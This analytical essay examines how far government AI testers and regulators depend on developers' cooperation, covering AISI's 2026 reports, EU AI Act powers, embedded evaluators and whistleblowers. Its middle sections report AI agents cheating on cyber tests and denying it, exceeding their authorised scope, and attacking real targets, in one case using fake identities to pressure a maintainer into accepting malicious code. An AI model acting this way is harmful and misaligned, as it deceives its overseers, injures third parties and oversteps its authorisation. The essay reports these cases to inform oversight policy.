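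The FAA's own organisation contributed to the problem. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials responsible for training said they did not. American law also lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work, and it had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing employees. With more engineers, or better communication between its departments, the FAA might have discovered the change without Boeing's help.

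After the first crash, the FAA learned what MCAS could do. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so. Boeing's deception can explain the 2017 training decision, but the delay in grounding the aircraft is harder to attribute to deception because the FAA had its own estimate of the danger.

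## Do AI testers hold back findings to keep their access?

Supervisors at the New York Fed were lenient with banks partly because they wanted the banks' help in future. A government AI tester has no enforcement powers to relax, but it chooses what to publish, and it will also need the companies' help with their next models.

### When silence would pay

A tester that finds something damaging has to weigh the value of publishing it against the risk of losing access. The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose access to the current model is worth 10 to the tester, and access to each later model is worth 0.8 times as much as access to the one before. Future access is then worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + …, or 40 in total. If publishing raises the chance of losing all of it by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 4, so the tester publishes a finding only if doing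 so is worth more than 4.

This tester would therefore publish serious findings but hold back lesser ones for fear of losing access. Outsiders who saw only the serious findings might think it had no such fear.

The result depends heavily on what the tester expects. If the developer would withhold only its next model, the expected loss is 0.8. The factor of 0.8 also allows for the chance that access will end for unrelated reasons. A tester that thinks this is likely has less to lose, so with a factor of 0.5, future access is worth 10 and the expected loss is 1. By this reasoning, Washington's reported intervention in September 2026 should have made AISI bolder. But if the same events had convinced AISI that publishing raised the risk of losing access by 40 percentage points, the expected loss would be 4 again.

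A government tester can also report in private. Suppose a serious finding is worth 12 if the public learns of it, and ministers and the developer could achieve 9 of that by acting on a confidential report. Publication then adds only 3, too little to justify risking the tester's access, so the tester keeps even a serious finding from the public. The government it answers to still learns of the finding, but Parliament, the developer's customers and other governments do not.

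### Whether a developer would withdraw access

Withdrawing a tester's access prevents later publications but can't undo earlier ones, and the developer loses the benefits of the testing. Suppose that, for each release, a developer expects damaging publications to do it 6 units of harm, while the faults that testers find are worth 5 units to it and the government's goodwill is worth 3. Withdrawal would avoid 6 units of harm but lose 8 units of benefit, so a tester should not take the threat of withdrawal seriously. If private testers could find most of the same faults, the government's testing might be worth only 1 unit instead of 5. Withdrawal would then lose only 4 units of benefit, and the threat would be credible.

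A developer might also withdraw a tester's access, even at a loss to itself, to warn other testers. But refusing access can attract news coverage, as Anthropic's refusal did over Mythos 5.1. The developer could instead keep lending models but give testers less time or leave the safeguards on. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, and the developer could usually give a respectable reason for it.

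*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that outside testing can expose a model to theft, tampering or leaked passwords, and that developers restrict access because of these risks, which leaves evaluators short of information. The study drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers private evaluators, not government ones, but a developer could raise the same concerns with either. A tester that lost some of its access after an unwelcome report could not easily tell whether the developer was worried about security or annoyed by the report.

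### What AISI published, and what happened next

AISI published several unflattering results in 2026. In July it reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Because the report criticised five models at once, no single developer had much reason to feel singled out.

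The August report was more pointed. AISI had instructed seven models to break into simulated networks. The models had live internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

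AISI wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world. It also blamed itself for leaving the internet open, having no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and misconfiguring some of the tasks. Anyone judging the models needed to know these facts, though a suspicious reader might take the admissions as a way of sparing the developers.

The August report is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because AISI had little to gain by staying silent. A maintainer and a member of the public had already seen the malicious code, and AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosted it, so AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet.

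AISI's follow-up in October is better evidence because outsiders wouldn't have noticed if AISI had withheld the results. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked as often as before. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then go ahead, often after wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

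AISI needed to use Mythos 5 again to run the new experiments, so it evidently kept its access to that model after the August report. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A company that publishes such a figure about its own model has little reason to punish a tester for publishing something similar.

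OpenAI also kept cooperating. In its response to the August incident, OpenAI (2026) thanked AISI and said it looked forward to continuing their work. It gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before release, and AISI's tests found that Astra sometimes went outside its permitted scope. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which AISI could not have run without OpenAI's help.

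| AISI's publication in 2026 | Developer | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April and May: versions of the Mythos preview complete simulated attacks | Anthropic | AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch |
| August: agents take unsanctioned actions against real targets | Mostly Anthropic, also OpenAI | OpenAI provided GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 |
| September: Astra sometimes exceeds its scope in simulations | OpenAI | AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December |
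| October: Mythos 5 keeps attacking despite evidence that its target is real | Anthropic | Not known |
| December: two Astra models break into a hardened simulated network | OpenAI | Too recent to tell |

The April, May and December results may not have hurt the developers much. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of the Mythos preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that in December both Astra models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Such findings alarm security officials but also advertise how capable the product is. The results on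 cheating and unsanctioned actions are a better test of whether a tester will publish findings that could hurt a developer, because they suggest that customers can't trust the model.

The events after August are also consistent with punishment. The report was far worse for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and Anthropic then withheld a model while OpenAI provided one. But Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from every foreign tester, and if it had wanted to punish AISI, it probably would not have published its own findings alongside AISI's in October.

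Never losing access after publishing critical findings would prove little, because AISI has published so few of them. It published four sets of results critical of models' behaviour between July and October. If each had carried an independent 10% risk of losing access, as in the invented example, AISI would still have had a 66% chance of keeping access throughout. At a 30% risk, the chance would have been 24%. The record is therefore some evidence against a severe threat, but it can't rule out one large enough to make AISI hold back minor findings, and AISI's publications would look the same if it had.

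### When the developer tells the story

A tester may leave it to the developer to announce what it found, and GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's launch announcement said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The announcement left out independent tests in which Astra had attempted simulated attacks on software projects and created fake identities. Those results appeared only in the system card, a long technical document published with the model. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in drawing attention to them. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* attributes the finding on simulated attacks to AISI, and adds that Astra sometimes went beyond a task's limits even when the task stated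 them explicitly.

AISI published its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. TNW reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra looked worse behaved than its predecessor in these results but better behaved in OpenAI's. The tests differed, so both may be accurate, but customers who read only the launch announcement saw OpenAI's more favourable results.

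AISI may have needed the time to finish its analysis, and OpenAI did put the unwelcome results in the system card, so the delay doesn't show that AISI was afraid. OpenAI also disclosed there that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But a developer decides how prominent each finding is in its system card and can change the text. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a revision six days after publication, in which the company said more about the limits of its own alignment tests.

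AISI has sometimes left it to the companies to publish the details of joint work. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes work with Anthropic and OpenAI in a few paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the rest. The companies know best what they fixed, but they also have a strong incentive to write about faults they have already repaired, and a reader can't tell from such posts whether AISI found others.

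A developer with a contractual right to approve a tester's text could block a sentence without threatening the tester. A narrower right to check for trade secrets or dangerous technical detail is easier to defend, but a developer could also use it to block embarrassing results, since these often contain confidential detail. Neither AISI's nor OpenAI's account of the August incident mentions either right.

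The dates suggest that OpenAI had about a day to ask for changes to the August report. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, and OpenAI's own post, which links to AISI's, appeared on 4 August. Anthropic had much longer before the October publications. Kumari describes these as a joint review, while The Indian Express says Anthropic did its analysis independently. If there was cooperation, it did not keep the harshest findings out.

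Private testers lack government backing, so losing a developer's cooperation could harm them more. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, was in a similar position to AISI in July. One of its test environments was mistakenly connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website. OpenAI described the incident in the same post as AISI's, while Irregular was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing, "reflected in the depth of evaluation we were able to conduct". Such thanks are ordinary courtesy, but Irregular was also acknowledging that OpenAI decided how deep the evaluation could go.

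AISI said it intended to have METR, a private evaluator, review the August incident. An outside review is useful for catching AISI's mistakes, but less so for checking whether AISI is too timid with developers, because METR also needs their cooperation.

Developers can also influence what the public learns by choosing who gets access. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied the programmes that six developers ran for outside researchers. They concluded that control over access let developers favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. Some researchers also risked having their accounts suspended for testing a model's weaknesses. The study is two years old and doesn't cover government testers. But if developers select testers this way, the public record will be too favourable even when testers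 publish everything they find.

### Open-weight models as a comparison

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. Testers need no permission to examine these open-weight models, and the developer can't revoke their access. If fear of losing access keeps testers quiet, we would expect them to publish a larger share of their findings about open-weight models than about closed ones.

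A simple count of AISI's publications suggests otherwise. In 2026 it published at least six pieces about named closed models: two on the Mythos preview, two on the Mythos 5 incident and two on OpenAI's Astra models. It has also published at least one piece on open-weight models, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

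This count can't settle the question, because it leaves out the evaluations that AISI never published. Suppose a tester evaluated 20 closed models and published reports on eight, and evaluated five open-weight models and published reports on four. It would have published twice as many reports on closed models, but would have reported on only 40% of the closed models it tested, compared with 80% of the open-weight ones. The published totals for AISI's and CAISI's evaluations don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, so they can't be used to calculate these rates.

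Full figures would still be hard to interpret, mainly because of national rivalry. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese, while the closed models that AISI and CAISI test before release are mostly American. Hurel and colleagues note that since 2025, CAISI's mandate has included looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. If CAISI published harsher reports on Chinese open-weight models than on American closed ones, it might be following that mandate rather than protecting its access.

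Secrecy would distort the comparison too. CAISI can test closed models in classified environments, and officials may withhold those results from the public for reasons unrelated to keeping the developer's goodwill. On the other hand, a responsible tester might say less about an open-weight model's weaknesses, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can fix a closed model before the tester publishes a flaw. Closed models also tend to be more capable, which gives testers a good reason to write about them more often.

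A fairer comparison would be between closed American models and open-weight models from American developers that have no closed models to withhold. Rivalry with China would then matter much less, and the tester would lose no access by criticising the open-weight models. The comparison would also need a list of every model tested, whether or not a report followed. The British government won't say which models AISI tests, and the American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

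## Would legal powers, in-house expertise or second sources reduce the dependence?

Legal powers, expert staff and additional informants each address a different part of a tester's dependence on the developer. A tester with the legal power to demand access to a model would not have to worry about losing that access when it published its findings. But it might still need the developer to explain those findings, and it would know about a failure inside the company only if somebody reported it.

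### Legal powers in the European Union

In May 2026 the European Commission, like AISI, depended on AI companies' willingness to give it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings. The EU had passed its AI Act in 2024, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

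The Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August and can now demand documents and information from the developers of these models. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act lets it appoint outside experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

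The Commission first used these powers in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It wrote to leading developers to ask about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

It is unclear how far these letters bound the companies. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that when the Office supervises AI systems rather than models, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer.

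The companies answered anyway, but on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

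A regulator can't obtain facts that the developer hasn't discovered, but the law can require the developer to look for them. The Act obliges developers of the riskiest models to test them and to document serious incidents. These duties also help the regulator interpret a developer's silence. In the earlier disclosure example, a firm could hide a bad report because the regulator didn't know whether the firm had one. If every developer must run certain tests, a developer that shows no results has either broken the law by not running them or is hiding the results.

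### What a penalty can and can't do

A developer can answer exactly what a regulator asks in a letter and volunteer nothing else, so the regulator's questions limit what it can learn through a legal power. Supporters of legal powers can reply that a developer at least risks a penalty if it withholds information.

The deterrent effect of a fine depends on its size, which the law sets, and on the chance of detection, which depends largely on the regulator's staff. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion for withholding a test result that would cost it €200 million to disclose. If the Commission has a 5% chance of discovering the omission, the expected fine is €75 million, so staying silent is cheaper. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is €300 million and disclosure is cheaper. Under a voluntary agreement the expected fine is zero, however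 good the regulator is at spotting omissions.

This example shows the law at its strongest, because it assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year. He thought that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. By November the Commission had only asked questions, which Virkkunen described as always the first step.

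*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute how far the Act covers the agents' attacks. Many of these attacks happened during testing, before the developer had put the model on sale. If the Act doesn't fully cover that period, the Commission's powers will be weakest during the stage that outsiders know least about.

Formal powers may also make developers less forthcoming. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Once a wrong answer can bring a fine, a company has good reason to let its lawyers write the answers, and an engineer who would have explained an odd result over the phone may wait for a written question. Developers may also investigate less if they fear a regulator will use their discoveries against them.

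Other governments have gone less far or are moving more slowly. In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An auditor can find problems that a regulator would not have raised in a letter, but much depends on who chooses the auditor and which records the auditor may open. Britain still has not given AISI the power to demand models, and an American order could stop companies from complying with such a demand.

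### In-house expertise

In November 2026 three civil-society groups told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties in the EU AI Act rest on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal right to request such information, but it needs people who can tell whether the answers are true.

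In-house expertise helps even if the regulator still uses the firm's information. In the cheap-talk example, the firm wanted strictness to be 0.1 lower than the danger, and its vague message cut the regulator's expected error from 0.083 to 0.031. Suppose the regulator's own analysts can find out only whether the danger is above or below 0.5. That finding alone reduces the error to 0.021. If the firm knows what the analysts found and then sends a message, the error falls to 0.015.

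The firm now reveals less than before. Within each half of the scale, it can credibly separate only the most dangerous tenth of products from the rest. If the analysts could narrow the danger to a range 0.4 wide, the firm would say nothing useful, but the error would still be only 0.013. A regulator with good analysts can therefore make better decisions even though it learns less from the firm.

Experts are also more likely to notice a missing test, because they know which tests a careful developer would run. They may discount a flattering account more accurately than the students in Cai and Wang's experiment did. A firm that knows the regulator could do the work itself also has a reason to send better information.

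Governments have trouble paying for such people and keeping them. CAISI has only $10 million a year. METR, the private evaluator, said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, though it may spend that money over several years. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion, roughly 60 times AISI's annual budget. The price would cover technology as well as staff, but it gives an idea of what governments must compete with.

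CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* relayed reports that Chris Fall would be its new director, but by November it again had no permanent head. The EU AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and Virkkunen has pointed to the Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts. Such a panel can advise on what to ask, but it can't replace full-time staff who run tests and read the answers.

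Turnover wastes expertise even when an agency can hire. An analyst who needs a year to become useful and leaves after two has spent half that time learning the job. If the analyst stays four years, that share falls to a quarter.

Many people who understand frontier models learned about them inside the companies that build them, and others hope to work there. An agency that refused to hire former industry staff would lose much of the expertise it needs. Beim proposed a three-year ban on bank supervisors joining the industry they regulate. A similar ban for AI regulators would make them less likely to favour a future employer, but also make the job less attractive to people whose skills are in demand mainly at a few AI companies.

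Even excellent staff can't examine a model they don't have, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

### When two informants reveal more than one

A regulator can also consult someone else who knows what the firm knows. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. The decision-maker never gains from consulting the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but always gains if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, letting the experts rebut each other may reveal the whole truth.

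A simpler arrangement, in which the regulator questions the two informants separately, shows why their interests matter. Suppose the danger is 0.6. A developer wants strictness of 0.5, a campaign group wants 0.7, and both know the true level of danger. The regulator will accept any figure they agree on. If the developer reports a lower figure than the group, the regulator will choose the group's figure or the developer's plus 0.2, whichever is higher.

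If the developer says 0.5 and the group says 0.6, the regulator chooses 0.7, so the developer does worse than if it had been honest. If the developer says 0.6 and the group says 0.7, the regulator chooses 0.8. This is just as far from the group's preferred 0.7 as the truthful answer would have been, so the group gains nothing either. (Near the top of the scale the rule needs adjusting, because strictness can't exceed 1.)

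If the campaign group were replaced by another developer that also wants 0.5, the regulator could adopt the higher of their two figures, so that neither would gain by lying alone. But if both said 0.5, both would get what they want, and neither would have reason to correct the other. A regulator that expected this would discount what they said and be back to relying on vague messages.

A regulator may therefore learn little more from five AI companies than from one, at least on questions where they all want lighter rules. Rivals are more useful sources when a rule would hurt one and help another.

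The theory also assumes that both informants know the truth. A campaign group may have the right interests but no knowledge of a model that only its developer can run. Outside evaluators could have both the right interests and the knowledge, but they usually need the developer's permission to study the model, so a regulator that relies on them still depends indirectly on the developer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

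Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as AISI has, that this is too late to catch risks that arise while a company is using the model internally. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by testing the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

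In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The two companies have carried out their promises differently.

Anthropic started giving METR access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the METR team has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published analysis.

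OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publish findings.

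Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

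The publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are also restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that evidence is missing, which they often don't know when they read a developer's own report. Apollo calls its right to disclose such limits an essential part of the agreement.

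Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Supervisors at the New York Fed had legal powers that METR lacks, yet they deferred to banks partly because they needed bankers to explain things to them.

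Whether an evaluator counts as a second source depends on who pays it and what else it does for the developer. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The article also says that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Their argument is sound, though the signatories would also benefit from a rule that excluded competitors such as Accenture.

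All these arrangements are voluntary, so the developer can narrow or end them. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reported on 1 December that Hungary has proposed that the EU require independent evaluators in frontier laboratories. If a law also entitled the regulator to see evidence that developers removed from published reports, the regulator would learn more without putting its own staff inside every company.

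### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator about a problem without the developer's consent. According to Help Net Security, the EU AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for people who work with developers and can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain through a separate channel, and they may have a strong commercial interest in exposing the model's faults.

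The two-informant theory suggests that a hostile source is a useful check on a flattering one, even though a whistleblower with a grievance may exaggerate. Often the bigger problem is that an employee has seen only part of what happened. A regulator also can't plan its work around anonymous reports, because they arrive only when somebody chooses to send them.

People who speak up may also lose their jobs. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That fear could make staff less open even if OpenAI's account is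 correct.

### Private regulators under government licence

Another proposal would have private organisations do much of the regulating. Under the plan of Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, a government would set the results it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It would license private regulators, check whether they achieved those results, and require firms to hire one. The private regulators would compete to develop better methods of oversight. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules themselves, while leaving standards to industry gives private companies decisions that belong to voters. (Clark works at Anthropic.)

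In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in which developers that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Government would authorise and supervise several such bodies. Ball would regulate the company as a whole instead of individual models, so oversight could cover systems that a developer uses only internally.

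Private regulators could pay higher salaries than governments. But a regulator that needs developers' business has a reason to go easy on them, and developers have a reason to choose a lenient one. Both proposals rely on government supervision to prevent this. Supervision works well if failures are common enough to count, as with fraudulent bank payments, but the worst AI accidents would be rare. Suppose developers under a careful regulator have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, compared with 3% under a careless one. After five years, the careful regulator would have a 95% chance of a clean record, and the careless one would have an 86% chance. A government that judged them by disasters alone could hardly tell them apart, so it would have to inspect their methods, which requires the expertise it lacked.

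### Security and levels of access

Each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another target. In two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes no sensitive information was exposed. Regulators face the same problem. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received, its spokesman gave no specifics, The Decoder reported.

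Hurel and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators adopt a common set of access levels, based on work by Charnock and colleagues, and match security measures to each type of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model requests, read its answers and see basic documentation |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, retrain it on new examples and read more detailed documentation |
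| White-box | Examine the model's weights and training data, along with the developer's internal test results and security design |

Deeper access allows more accurate testing but makes a leak more damaging. Safeguards could include limiting how long access lasts and giving each evaluator only the access a particular test requires. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that security concerns not hinder evaluations that are critical to safety.

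Shared levels would help people who read evaluators' reports. Readers can learn much more about what an evaluator might have missed from "black-box access for five days" than from "early access". Agreed safeguards would also make it harder for a developer to use security as an excuse, because the developer would have to say which safeguard was missing. But the framework doesn't specify how much access is enough. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but there is no agreed definition of "sufficient" there either.

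Having evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft, because the model doesn't have to be moved off-site. But it also gives the developer more control over what the evaluators see and whom they meet.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand information and models | On the developer's willingness to share | On its explanations, and on its finding its own failures | Less informal cooperation, legal disputes, possible conflict with American orders |
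| In-house experts | On the developer's interpretation of the evidence | On its permission to examine unreleased models | High salaries, staff turnover, ties to industry |
| Embedded evaluators | On the developer's own account of training and internal use | On the terms it sets, unless a law fixes them | Security risks, and evaluators who may grow too close to the company |
| Whistleblowers | On what the developer chooses to report | On employees' willingness to speak and their partial knowledge | Risk to careers, possible leaks of secrets |
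| Licensed private regulators | On government's own scarce technical staff | On regulators that need developers' business | Fees, and competition that may reward leniency |
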